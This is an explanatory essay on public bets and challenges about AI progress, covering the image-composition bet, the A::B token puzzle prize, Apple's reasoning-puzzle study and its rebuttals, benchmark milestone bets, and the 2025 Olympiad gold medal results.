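The 2025 result doesn't depend on generous grading. A stricter judge might have called the ball orange, and one reader saw nothing in the cat picture that identified the background as a factory, but Alexander would still have won with three passes if both pictures had failed. Having ten tries didn't matter either, if every first image was correct. A generator with a 10% success rate would get all five right on the first try about once in 100,000 attempts, and one with a 50% rate would do it about 3% of the time.

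The date worked well because it let Alexander continue the bet after his early claim failed. The choice of judge also worked well, though Gwern doesn't seem to have ruled on anything until 2025. The phrase "correct in every particular" sounds strict but worked badly, because it left graders to decide how red a ball must be and whether an astronaut is holding a fox that stands on his hand. The grammar also left it unclear whether the man or the cat should wear the top hat, though most of Surge AI's workers chose the cat. Alexander and Vitor could have prevented many of these arguments by writing down what each picture had to contain, such as overalls or a pitchfork for the farmer. They avoided a dispute in 2025 mainly because the pictures had improved so much.

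### Does drawing the fox require a world model?

Vitor lost his bet, but his argument could still be right. He thought that combining details correctly required a world model, so the pictures could mean either that ChatGPT 4o has one or that the task never needed one. Alexander thinks there is no fundamental difference between the two, because he regards understanding as matching very deep patterns. The result does count against Vitor's forecast that solving the problem would be about as hard as building human-level AI, since 4o has drawn these scenes and is clearly not human-level.

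Alexander was right about the outcome but too optimistic about the speed. He had expected the problems to go away in months, but by his own grading no model fairly earned three passes for about two and a half years. In 2022 he had cited Imagen's supposed win as a sign that AI was progressing faster than expected, but he later withdrew the win, so it no longer supports that claim.

The evidence for scaling is weaker still. Alexander imagined a DALL-E 3 that was bigger but otherwise similar, which would have been a good test of scaling, but outsiders can't tell how much of the real DALL-E 3's improvement came from size. Readers of Astral Codex Ten also pointed out that 4o generates images differently. Previously, a language model wrote a prompt for a separate diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture by adjusting the pixels. In 4o, one system handles language and images much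 more closely together. In his 2022 post, Alexander credited "simple scaling and normal progress", and a new design could easily count as normal progress.

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agreed that Alexander had won but rejected the suggestion, in the opening of Alexander's victory post, that 4o had mastered compositionality. Marcus had thought the bet was stupid from the start because of contamination, and he accused Alexander of ignoring the problem.

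The worry that 4o had memorised examples was reasonable. In 2022 Surge AI asked its workers to draw robot farmers in a cathedral with a red basketball, and published several of the drawings. So a commenter on the 2025 post, probably Alexander, was not quite right to argue that the risk was small because nobody except an AI had ever made pictures for the bet. But the drawings affect only one prompt, and 4o also did well on new ones. Marcus himself reports that it correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top. A reader asked for a horse riding a cowboy, a variation on Marcus's favourite example, and got a very good picture. Memorised examples therefore can't explain most of the improvement.

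### Harder pictures

Alexander ended his victory post with a prompt that 4o got wrong. He asked for a fox wearing lipstick, holding a red basketball under one arm and reading a newspaper with a particular headline, with a raven on its shoulder holding a key in its mouth. In the picture, the raven sat on something like an extra shoulder that wasn't properly attached to the fox. One reader also thought the key was stuck to the underside of the beak.

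Alexander compares this to a person who hears a long description once and has to keep all of it in mind. He expects models to succeed when they can draw part of a picture, check it against the prompt and continue. The explanation is plausible. A reader repaired the picture in Google's Gemini in two steps, first adding a bird on the other shoulder and then removing the badly placed one. But Alexander concedes that developers might have to add the planning by hand. If they do, solving the harder prompt will be even weaker evidence about scaling than solving the original five.

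Marcus's example was a stage with five characters, including a one-armed person, a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. 4o failed it four times in a row. In the first picture the person had two arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had one wheel. 4o did fail to follow the description, but these errors may not all be failures of compositionality. Nearly every bicycle in the training data has wheels, and a model can know which object a detail belongs to and still have trouble drawing something so unusual. The same difficulty occurs with a single object. When a reader asked for a clock showing 4:50, the hands stayed at ten past ten on every attempt, and once 4o changed the numbers on the dial instead.

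A better test would separate these two problems. A tester could ask for ordinary objects in new arrangements, such as a blue cup on a red book beside a green shoe, and gradually add more objects, then ask for single unusual objects, such as a bicycle without wheels. If a model did well on both tasks but still failed Marcus's stage, the difficulty would be combining many details at once.

Marcus offered Alexander a new bet in July 2025. He had found half a dozen failures in less than an hour, and he predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. He didn't define "easy" or name a judge, so the offer has much the same problem as his earlier one on GPT-4.

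A picture from 2026 suggests that generators have continued to improve. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) posted an image of a horse riding an astronaut, who rides a pelican, which rides a bicycle. ChatGPT Images 2.0 made it from a prompt that asked for this arrangement. But this is a single picture that Willison chose to share. The astronaut also has prehensile toes, and the model added a police car, a slice of pizza and a road sign reading "WHY ARE YOU LIKE THIS". Alexander and Vitor's terms don't settle whether an extra object makes a picture incorrect.

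## Can a puzzle that grows longer settle whether a model reasons?

Alexander and Vitor's bet left people arguing about what was in a picture. A puzzle made of symbols avoids such arguments because a program can check the answer. Testers can also make the puzzle harder by making it longer. Two well-known attempts to show that language models can't reason, one in 2024 and one in 2025, used such puzzles. The models did fail in both, but no one could tell from the scores alone whether they lacked an ability or made occasional mistakes.

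### Four rules and a $10,000 prize

In April 2024 the programmer Victor Taelin posted what he called "a simple puzzle GPTs will NEVER solve". By GPTs he meant transformer models of any size. The puzzle, A::B, has four tokens: `A#`, `#A`, `B#` and `#B`. A problem is a row of these tokens. Whenever the # signs of two neighbours face each other, the solver replaces the pair, following four rules that Taelin gives in *GPTs dumb*.

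| Pair | Replacement |
| --- | --- |
| `A# #A` | nothing |
| `A# #B` | `#B A#` |
| `B# #A` | `#A B#` |
| `B# #B` | nothing |

So matching letters disappear and different letters swap places. His worked example is `B# A# #B #A B#`.

1. `A# #B` swap places, which gives `B# #B A# #A B#`.
2. `B# #B` disappear, which leaves `A# #A B#`.
3. `A# #A` disappear, which leaves `B#`.

The last token has no neighbour, so the answer is `B#`.

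A prediction-market question, *Will GPT-5 be able to solve A::B system puzzles consistently*, quotes Taelin's original post. He claimed that most children could learn the puzzle and solve it in a minute, and that the models' failure proved they had "0 reasoning capabilities outside of their training set". He suggested looking for new algorithms before spending trillions on training a GPT. The problem he posted, `A# B# B# #A B# #A #B`, reduces to `#A B# B#` in seven replacements.

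Taelin then offered $10,000 to anyone who could prove him wrong, but on twelve-token problems, and was accused of moving the goalposts. In *A::B Prompting Challenge*, he replied that the seven-token problem was only an example, but conceded that his original statement was "absolutely wrong" because GPTs can obviously solve problems of that length. Anyone who had bet on the original wording would already have lost. There are only 4⁷ = 16,384 seven-token problems, compared with nearly 17 million twelve-token problems.

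Longer rows also need more work. Tokens with the # on the right move right, the others move left, and any two of them meet at most once. A row of *n* tokens (for even *n*) therefore takes at most

$$\left(\frac{n}{2}\right)^2$$

replacements, which is 36 for twelve tokens and 100 for twenty. Most problems are much easier than that. Taelin puts the average for twelve tokens at six.

Entrants chose any public transformer model and wrote a prompt of up to 8,000 tokens, which could contain anything, including worked examples. The model had to write out each solution in a single response of at most 32,000 tokens, without running code, using the internet or being trained further on the puzzle. A winning prompt had to get the model to solve 45 of 50 random problems. To prevent copying, entrants first posted a hash of their prompt, a fingerprint that anyone can compute from the text but nobody can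 turn back into it. The earliest hash of a working prompt would win.

These terms are much more precise than anything Marcus and Alexander agreed on. But Taelin offered a prize rather than a bet. He could lose $10,000 and couldn't win anything, so the offer doesn't imply a probability. On whether he was confident that nobody would win, he wrote "Actually not!", which is much less certain than "NEVER", and explained that he had chosen twelve tokens to make a solution possible.

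### Beaten in two days

The best models began with a success rate of about 10%, and entrants raised it above 90% within 48 hours, according to *Anime pfp anon eclipses $10k A::B prompting challenge*. Taelin announced that Bob, who posts as futuristfrog, had beaten the challenge. Taelin offered another $2,500 for the cheapest prompt that worked. The entry that won this prize used Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and cost $2.76 for twelve problems. Another entrant reported solving 11 out of 12 with GPT-4.

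The main test was harder to pass than the one for the second prize. A prompt that solves 80% of problems would get at least 45 out of 50 right only about 5% of the time, but it would get the 10 out of 12 needed for the second prize about 56% of the time.

The result refuted the claim that transformers can't do symbolic work of this length. It isn't direct evidence about scaling, because the models were already public when Taelin announced the challenge. People succeeded by finding better prompts, as they had with some of Marcus's questions.

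The prompts explained the procedure in detail, so the challenge didn't show that models could have worked it out from four rules and an example. A commenter on the prediction market called the solution "comically long and verbose". This is a good objection to the claim that the challenge proved GPT-4 reasons like a person. It doesn't support Taelin's claim, though, because he had said that GPTs couldn't carry out long symbolic manipulations, and the rules let entrants explain the procedure. The result also depended on the model, since the second-prize winner had tried Claude 3 Sonnet, a cheaper model from the same family, but it made too many mistakes.

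Some of the early failures may have had a cause other than poor reasoning. Another commenter on the market suspected that the software was splitting symbols like `#B` awkwardly before the model processed them. GPT-4 made only one mistake on the problem when the tokens were renamed A, B, C and D and it was given a few extra instructions.

One entry in the contest shows how a score can mislead. It solved 8 of 12 problems, but only one of the four misses was a wrong answer. In the other three, the model reached its limit of 4,096 output tokens before it finished. The rules counted unfinished answers as misses, so the entry scored 67% even though eight of its nine finished answers were correct.

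### Small errors over many steps

Taelin conceded the seven-token puzzle and allowed that he might lose at twelve tokens, but he still claimed that "no GPT will ever tackle 20-token instances without using a code interpreter". He thought a dedicated person could solve them almost every time. As evidence, he cited the human calculators of the Mathematical Tables Project, who multiplied 20-digit numbers with more than 99% success.

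A model can do much worse on longer problems without finding any single step harder. Suppose it gets each step right with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and it never recovers from a mistake. Its chance of completing *n* steps is

$$p^n$$

A model with 99% accuracy per step would complete the longest twelve-token problems (36 steps) about 70% of the time and the longest twenty-token problems (100 steps) about 37% of the time. With 99.9% accuracy, those figures would be 96% and 90%.

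Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the longest task that a model can complete with success rate *s*:

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

For a 50% success rate, *H* is 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 693 steps at 99.9% and 6,931 steps at 99.99%. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would hardly change the score on a benchmark of one-step questions, but it makes the longest manageable task ten times as long.

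Nobody seems to have published a count of how often reasoning models solve twenty-token A::B problems without tools. The prediction-market question required GPT-5 to solve problems of at least that length with "good consistency", from the original description alone. Traders at one point put the chance at 78%, but it is hard to find out how the market ended.

Indirect evidence makes it very likely that the "ever" in Taelin's claim is already wrong. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of common words with a number attached to each, then a series of words, and asked for a running total. GPT-5, using its reasoning mode, could do more than 2,100 steps in one response. Claude 4 Sonnet came second with 432. If those are the lengths that the models complete half the time, which is the paper's usual threshold, GPT-5 gets about 99.97% of steps right and would complete 100 steps about 97% of the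 time, compared with about 85% for Claude 4 Sonnet. These are rough estimates, because adding numbers isn't the same as swapping tokens. Reasoning models count under Taelin's rules, since they are transformers and write the whole answer themselves.

The models may also have been trained on such puzzles. A program can generate endless A::B problems and check the answers, so the puzzle is well suited to reinforcement learning. *REASONING GYM* (2025), a library of more than 100 kinds of task for training reasoning models, includes one called "ab", with 10 tokens in the easy version and 25 in the hard one. A model trained on it could solve Taelin's puzzle without getting any better at unfamiliar ones.

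### Apple's four puzzles

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple made a similar argument about reasoning models, with much more evidence. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, they chose four puzzles that they could enlarge without changing the rules.

In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. Only one disk can move at a time, and no disk may rest on a smaller one. To move *N* disks, you first move the top *N* − 1 to the spare peg, then the largest disk to its destination, then the other *N* − 1 on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so *N* disks take at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves.

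In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a line have to change sides without moving backwards. Blocks World requires restacking blocks in a new order.

| Puzzle | What the researchers increased | Fewest moves | Where the collapse came |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
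| Tower of Hanoi | Disks | 2ᴺ − 1 | Around 8 disks (255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Checkers of each colour | (N + 1)² − 1 | Around 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Pairs of actor and agent | Roughly in proportion to N | Around 3 pairs (11 moves) |
| Blocks World | Blocks | Roughly in proportion to N | Varied, but complete by 30 blocks |

The main models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, each compared with a version that doesn't reason at length before answering. Each model tried each puzzle size 25 times and could write up to 64,000 tokens. A program then checked the list of moves, and a single illegal move meant failure.

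The ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models on the smallest puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both scored close to zero on the largest. The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles grew, but shortly before their scores collapsed they began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not learned to solve planning problems in a general way.

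Marcus took up the paper within days, in a Guardian column headlined *When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do*. The researchers cite one of his books when they call for more work on how models manipulate symbols. But the headline compares two different tasks. Many children can solve the puzzle with three disks, which takes seven moves. The models broke down at about eight disks, which takes at least 255 moves. At two seconds a move, that is more than eight minutes without a mistake. Someone with real disks also doesn't have to remember where they are. The paper gives no human scores for comparison.

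### Impossible crossings and long answers

Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which is dated the same day as Marcus's column, and credited Claude Opus with most of the writing. The reply's best point is that some of the puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs can never cross in a boat that holds three people, yet Apple's researchers tested those sizes and marked every attempt as a failure.

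That criticism is correct. In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the crossings with six or more pairs, although their stated reason is that a bigger boat would change the nature of the puzzle. They also point out that the models had mostly failed by three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves, and that the first illegal move often came around move four.

The argument about answer length is weaker. Lawsen estimates that a model needs about 10 tokens to write down one Hanoi move. Twelve disks would then take about 41,000 tokens, within the 64,000-token limit, and thirteen would exceed it at about 82,000. An earlier draft put the limit at about seven disks, near where the models' accuracy collapsed, because it wrongly assumed that models write out the whole list of moves again at every step. Lawsen corrected this, but the corrected estimate means that the models failed at several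 sizes for which they had more than enough tokens.

Lawsen's revised explanation is that models stop early without needing to. One model wrote that the pattern continued and it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Some failures may well have happened this way, which would fit the finding that models write less on the largest puzzles. But stopping early can't explain an illegal move. Shojaee and colleagues reply that with ten disks, the first error typically came within the first 100 or so moves of a solution that needs 1,023.

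Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with fifteen disks. Nearly all the programs were right, though there were too few trials for a reliable percentage. This shows that the models can produce the algorithm, but they could easily have memorised it, since the puzzle is a standard programming exercise. Apple's researchers had already found that supplying the algorithm made no difference, as you would expect if the models could already produce it and went wrong in carrying it out.

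Later tests also count against the argument about length. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google reasoning model, for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, and started each new request from the position it had reached. It still failed at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling from four disks onwards and often making legal moves back and forth without progress. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) allowed 30,000 tokens for a whole Hanoi solution, reported that no answers were cut off, and concluded that token limits were not the main problem.

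When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable versions of River Crossing, by contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four, which takes up to 200 moves. It also had little trouble with two-person boats, the size Apple's researchers used for three pairs. The hardest cases were four and five pairs in a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. Apple's result for this puzzle therefore partly reflected the models available at the time, and the number of pairs was a poor measure of difficulty.

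### A slip or a missing ability?

The table shows how often a model would complete the Tower of Hanoi if its accuracy per move stayed the same at every size.

| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | Almost never | 2% | 66% |

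A graph of the scores in the 99% column against the number of disks would seem to show a collapse, although the model is exactly as good at move 200 as at move 1. The score drops so steeply because every added disk doubles the number of moves. A model that didn't understand the puzzle beyond seven disks could produce nearly the same graph.

Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out one version of this explanation by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature 0. Its accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes, and slightly earlier on the Tower of Hanoi. But temperature 0 only removes errors caused by randomly choosing tokens. If the most probable move is wrong in one of every hundred positions, the mistakes still add up. Asking for a few moves at a time doesn't solve this, because the model still has to get every move right.

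Still, a constant error rate doesn't fit Apple's results very well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks. With ten, its first error came at around move 100, which suggests an error rate of about 1% per move, but at that rate it should have failed more than a quarter of the five-disk puzzles. With twelve disks, it sometimes failed before move 50. It seems to have made more errors per move on larger puzzles. Rare slips are an even less likely explanation for the River Crossing results, because a model would have to get about one move in four wrong to fail an 11-move puzzle 95% of the time.

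Error rates rise partly because mistakes lead to more mistakes. Sinha and colleagues edited the record of a model's earlier answers in the running-total task to include more or fewer errors. The more errors the record contained, the more often the model got the next step wrong. This happened even though they counted a step as correct if the model added the right number to a wrong total. Accuracy also fell somewhat as the task got longer when the record contained no errors.

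A tester could separate slips from a missing ability by taking several hundred positions from correct solutions of different sizes and asking the model for only the next move. This measures *p* directly. If *pⁿ* then predicts how often the model completes whole puzzles, slips are enough to explain the collapse. If the model does well on single moves but much worse than *pⁿ* on whole puzzles, the trouble comes from working through a long sequence. If it keeps failing in one kind of position, even when asked for only one move, it probably lacks an ability it needs.

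Retries would help confirm the answer. Suppose a model gets 1% of its moves wrong at random, and a program rejects each wrong move and lets the model try once more. The model would get a move wrong twice in a row only 0.01% of the time, and its chance of completing ten disks would rise from 0.003% to about 90%. A retry won't help if the model keeps proposing the same wrong move. The program has to compare each move with the shortest solution, because checking only whether moves are legal would have missed the back-and-forth moves of the two Gemini copies.

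Even a clear result would leave a disagreement about what "reasoning" means. Sinha and colleagues think mistakes in carrying out a known plan shouldn't count as an inability to reason. Shojaee and colleagues treat following logical steps reliably as part of reasoning, and compare letting a model use tools to letting a student use software in an exam on integration. Both are sensible uses of the word. But the number of steps matters more to the dispute between Marcus and Alexander, because counting trophies takes one or two. A model that makes an error every hundred steps would fail long Hanoi puzzles almost every time and still nearly always count the trophies correctly.

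The running-total task also gives some evidence about scaling. Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models of different sizes, which had to give each new total without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first step, but the larger ones stayed accurate for many more steps. Even the best, with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of still being right after 15 turns. Earlier errors still caused new ones in larger models, but not in reasoning models. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't manage even four steps in a single response, while DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason at length, managed more than 100. Size can't explain the difference, because both models are built on the same underlying network.

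## What happens when a bet rests on benchmarks or exams?

Benchmark scores are appealing to bet on because they are numbers, usually computed by someone other than the bettors. Between 2021 and 2023, several people who expected slow progress in AI made bets or stated odds about benchmarks and exams, and most have since lost. Some hadn't looked closely at the tests. Cases from 2026 show that errors in a test, or in the software that runs it, can mislead even a careful bettor.

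### Seven milestones

In April 2022, a post on the forum LessWrong estimated a more than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Besiroglu and Matthew Barnett, another forecaster of AI progress, thought this was much too high. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, they listed seven milestones and offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one would occur.

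1. A model scores above 80% in every subject of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects.
2. A laboratory trains a single model using more than 10³⁰ operations, or computing worth $1 billion at cloud prices.
3. A model scores above 90% on MATH, a set of high school competition problems, without a calculator.
4. A model solves more than 80% of the competition-level programming problems in the APPS benchmark on its first try.
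5. An AI wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO).
6. A robot does the dishes with an ordinary dishwasher and puts them away, without breaking any and nearly as fast as a person.
7. Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

They offered even odds for the period up to 1 January 2026. For the period up to 1 January 2030, they wanted odds of 3 to 1 in their favour.

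Each milestone had its own resolution criteria. For MATH, a public document had to report an average accuracy above 90%. The model couldn't use a calculator or run scripts, and a result didn't count if the developers had trained on any of the test problems.

The robot's criteria were longer. A credible video or report had to give the malfunction rate and allow a judge to time at least ten dishes. The robot had to complete more than 99% of full loading and unloading tests without an error, meaning anything with a reasonable chance of breaking a dish. It had to start from natural arrangements, without pre-programmed movements, and take less than 120% of the average human time given in a particular blog post. If the parties disagreed, they would email the paper or video's first author to ask whether the system qualified. That rule is generous to the other side, because the person they would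 ask built the robot.

The most important term was "no more than one". If each milestone has a probability *p* of occurring, independently of the others, the chance that at most one occurs is

$$(1-p)^7 + 7p(1-p)^6$$

This is about 50% when *p* is 23%. So someone who thought each of the seven milestones was unlikely could still have had good reason to bet against Barnett and Besiroglu at even odds. But the milestones weren't independent, because general progress in AI would make several of them more likely at once, and this correlation helped Barnett and Besiroglu. In the extreme case where either all seven occur or none do, a 23% chance for each would give them a 77% chance of winning.

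Two people accepted. Tomás B. staked $500 against $500 on the 2026 version, and Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against $500 on the 2030 version. Helm-Burger's odds implied a 75% chance of winning, and he stood to gain only 33% on his stake after nearly eight years. One commenter pointed out that an index fund would probably pay more.

Another commenter objected that the offer didn't contradict the post it was answering. A person who gives dangerous AI a 30% chance has no obvious reason to take a bet that needs a 75% chance to break even. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so anyone who took short timelines seriously should think them much more likely than that. This is reasonable, but it makes the bet a test of how soon AI would reach the benchmarks, and people can agree about that while disagreeing about the danger. Barnett thought he would probably lose the 2030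 bet, but he took it because he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even.

### Two early concessions

In June 2022, Google announced Minerva, a mathematics model that scored about 50% on the MATH benchmark, where the previous best had been 6.9%. Barnett lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to about 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet, which were his break-even probabilities.

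By November 2022, Barnett expected to lose. He conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Besiroglu conceded on 23 December, and both paid. The deadlines were still years away, and probably none of the seven milestones had been met under the bet's strict terms. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but Barnett doubted that it had passed 80% in all 57 subjects. He wrote that he didn't look forward to years of people declaring victory early.

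An early concession shows what the bettor now expects, but it doesn't confirm the prediction by itself. A commenter argued that Barnett should now accept the original post's claim and expect dangerous AI between 2025 and 2029, but Barnett disagreed. Over two years, his median date for an AI that scores very highly on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025, and his median for an AI that radically transforms the human condition had moved from about 2070 to 2047. He expected regulation, war and other setbacks to delay that transformation even if software became very impressive.

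### Looking at the questions afterwards

In a retrospective under the original offer, Barnett reviewed each milestone and decided that he had reasoned badly about almost all of them. The table compares his view with what had happened by the end of 2025.

| Milestone | Barnett's view in retrospect | By the end of 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | Guessing alone gives 25%, and the trend pointed above 90% | Average far above 80%, but "every subject" is doubtful |
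| Training run | The existing trend would have been enough | 10³⁰ operations not met, $1 billion unclear |
| MATH | About 80% of the problems are routine | Met |
| APPS | Incorrect programs could pass the tests | Probably within reach, but developers rarely reported this score |
| IMO gold | Easier than he had believed | Met |
| Robot | Still a sound prediction | Not met |
| Tesla | 100,000 miles is not very far | Not met |

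Barnett and Besiroglu would lose their even-odds bet if two of its milestones were met. Reasoning models passed 90% on MATH in 2024, and two laboratories reached the gold medal score in July 2025, so the pair would have lost about five months before the deadline if they had not conceded early.

Barnett's clearest mistake was misjudging MATH. He had relied on other people's descriptions of the dataset as very difficult, and he downloaded the problems only after Minerva's result. Many needed little more than substituting numbers into a formula. He also found that the earlier record of 6.9% came from a fine-tuned GPT-2, because the researchers hadn't fine-tuned anything larger. The jump to 50% therefore reflected several years of progress. He mainly concluded that the dataset was easy, and that language models hadn't become surprisingly good at maths.

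The test file was available in April, so anyone could have judged its difficulty before a machine passed it. One of Barnett's opponents agreed that existing models could probably have done much better than 6.9%, but thought this was another reason to expect faster progress. Barnett declined the opponent's offer of a second bet on a harder replacement for MATH.

His criticism of the MMLU milestone goes too far. With four options per question, a model that knows a fraction *k* of the answers and guesses the rest will score

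$$k + \frac{1-k}{4}$$

A score of 80% therefore means knowing about 73% of the answers. As a commenter noted, ordinary people score about 35%, which by the same formula means knowing 13%, so 80% shows considerable competence. The main problem with the milestone is that it requires 80% in every subject, so one flawed exam can block it. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked. A model that knew virology perfectly might well score below 80% on that exam.

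Barnett hadn't set the training-run milestone by extending a visible trend. Training computation had been doubling every six months, which would have multiplied it by 2⁷, or 128, in another three and a half years. The milestone's two thresholds, a billion dollars and 10³⁰ operations, were also badly mismatched. If a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a billion dollars buys about 7 × 10²⁶ operations, less than a thousandth of 10³⁰. Only the dollar threshold could have mattered, and laboratories don't publish enough about their training runs for a judge to apply it easily.

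Barnett was probably too hard on himself about the Tesla milestone. He thought self-driving technology was already quite good, and that most people drive more than 100,000 miles in a lifetime. Yet this milestone and the robot one were the two that clearly lagged. The criteria also required Tesla to publish error rates that included mistakes a human driver had prevented, so a capable car wouldn't have been enough without those figures.

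### The odds on an Olympiad gold medal

The Olympiad gives high school students six problems over two days, with four and a half hours each day. Each problem is worth seven points, so a perfect score is 42. Graders read full proofs. The problems are new every year, which removes much of the worry about contamination.

In November 2021, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, discussed how likely an AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by the end of 2025. Christiano, who had competed in the IMO in 2008, first put the chance at 4%. After looking through old problems and medal thresholds, he raised it to 8% but kept 4% for solving the single hardest problem. Yudkowsky gave gold at least a 16% chance. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) lists these numbers and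 explains how Christiano would score them.

They staked no money. Christiano proposed that Yudkowsky would earn one "bit" of credit if an AI won gold. A bit is a factor of two between the probabilities that two people gave to what actually happened:

$$\log_2 \frac{0.16}{0.08} = 1, \qquad \log_2 \frac{0.92}{0.84} \approx 0.13$$

The second figure is what Christiano would earn if no AI won gold. An onlooker who began by trusting the two equally would trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano if an AI won gold, and Christiano about 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky if none did. Christiano removed this advice from the main text after a reader called the update much too strong, since neither man had spent more than a few hours on the question.

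Yudkowsky and Christiano both expected no gold medal. A gold medal would be a win for Yudkowsky only in the sense that it would surprise him less. Christiano said in advance that it would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and of a hard takeoff, a very sudden jump in AI capability, from 30% to about 50%. He also described the prediction as mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in.

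In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. Human experts first translated the problems into formal languages, and the systems then computed for two to three days (Google DeepMind, 2025). Even a gold medal score would therefore have come after the time limit.

Traders had been following the bet through the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, which would resolve when either bettor acknowledged a success. In early 2025, they argued there about whether a newer model could qualify by passing the 2024 exam. Christiano ruled that out because an AI had to exist before the exam it took.

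Just before the 2025 contest, Christiano posted much more detailed terms. The system could write formal or ordinary proofs, but it had to finish each day's problems in four and a half hours and submit one answer per problem. A solution counted only if it was completely correct. The developers couldn't adjust the system after seeing the problems, or make a hundred full attempts and report the best. But the system could try a hundred approaches in parallel within one attempt if it chose between them automatically. He would let a company grade its own proofs as long as its conclusion looked defensible.

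Christiano admitted that the deadline was ambiguous, since Yudkowsky had once said "by end of 2025" while he had meant the July contest. He thought he would have given 10%, not 8%, if a company could attempt the 2025 problems until December. Days before the exam, the market's estimate of the chance of a gold medal was 45%.

### Who awarded the medals?

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had scored 35 out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, solving the first five and failing the sixth. The threshold for gold was 35, so one point fewer would have meant silver.

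Official Olympiad coordinators graded Google DeepMind's proofs, and the Olympiad's president confirmed the score. OpenAI asked three former medalists to grade its proofs, and all three had to agree. The Independent reported that the organisers recognised only Google DeepMind's result, because OpenAI hadn't officially entered.

They also disagreed about when to announce their results. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), companies that cooperated with the Olympiad had agreed to wait so that the students would be recognized first. OpenAI announced on the Saturday, after the closing ceremony, and Google waited until Monday. Noam Brown of OpenAI said a board member had asked the company to wait only until after the ceremony. This dispute has no bearing on whether the proofs were correct.

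The mathematician Terence Tao raised a more serious concern, which applies to both companies. A student team would do much better if it had several days per problem, if its members could work together, or if the team leader could submit only the best of six answers. Withdrawing silently after a bad day would help too. Tao said he wouldn't comment on any self-reported AI result whose method had not been disclosed in advance. Google's system explored several solutions in parallel and had good solutions to earlier problems and general hints about Olympiad questions. Official graders can certify a proof, but they can't tell from it how much computation or help went into it.

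Christiano's terms had already covered most of this. They allowed parallel work and self-grading, and Google DeepMind's officially graded result would have been enough without OpenAI's. He confirmed that the condition had been met, and the market resolved to yes.

A second market on the same medal seems to have gone the other way. *AI wins Math Olympiad in 2025* attracted about $1 million in trades. The question in its title was the same, but its rules named the websites of the IMO Grand Challenge and the Artificial Intelligence Math Olympiad as the sources for resolving it. In the last trades listed, a "No" share that would pay $1 if correct cost 99.9 cents, probably because neither site had declared a winner. In 2021, Yudkowsky had noticed that the Grand Challenge required developers to release the AI as open source before the contest, and had called this a "foolish little real-world obstacle".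 Someone who correctly predicted the gold medal could have lost money by ignoring that rule.

The other bet on a gold medal was for money. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes Kelvin's bet against Michael Vassar, a former president of the institute that Yudkowsky founded. They took their conditions from a question on the forecasting site Metaculus but dropped the open-source requirement, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed to rule on any dispute. Kelvin appears to have won on those terms in July 2025, though neither man seems to have announced a payment.

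### How much did the medals show?

Kelvin hoped the bet would make people commit to a view. He thought that once AI could beat humans at maths, humans would no longer be better at anything fundamental. Readers replied that Olympiad problems are known to have short solutions, which may not be true of research problems. One also expected maths to be unusually easy for machines, because a program can check formal proofs and so provide unlimited practice.

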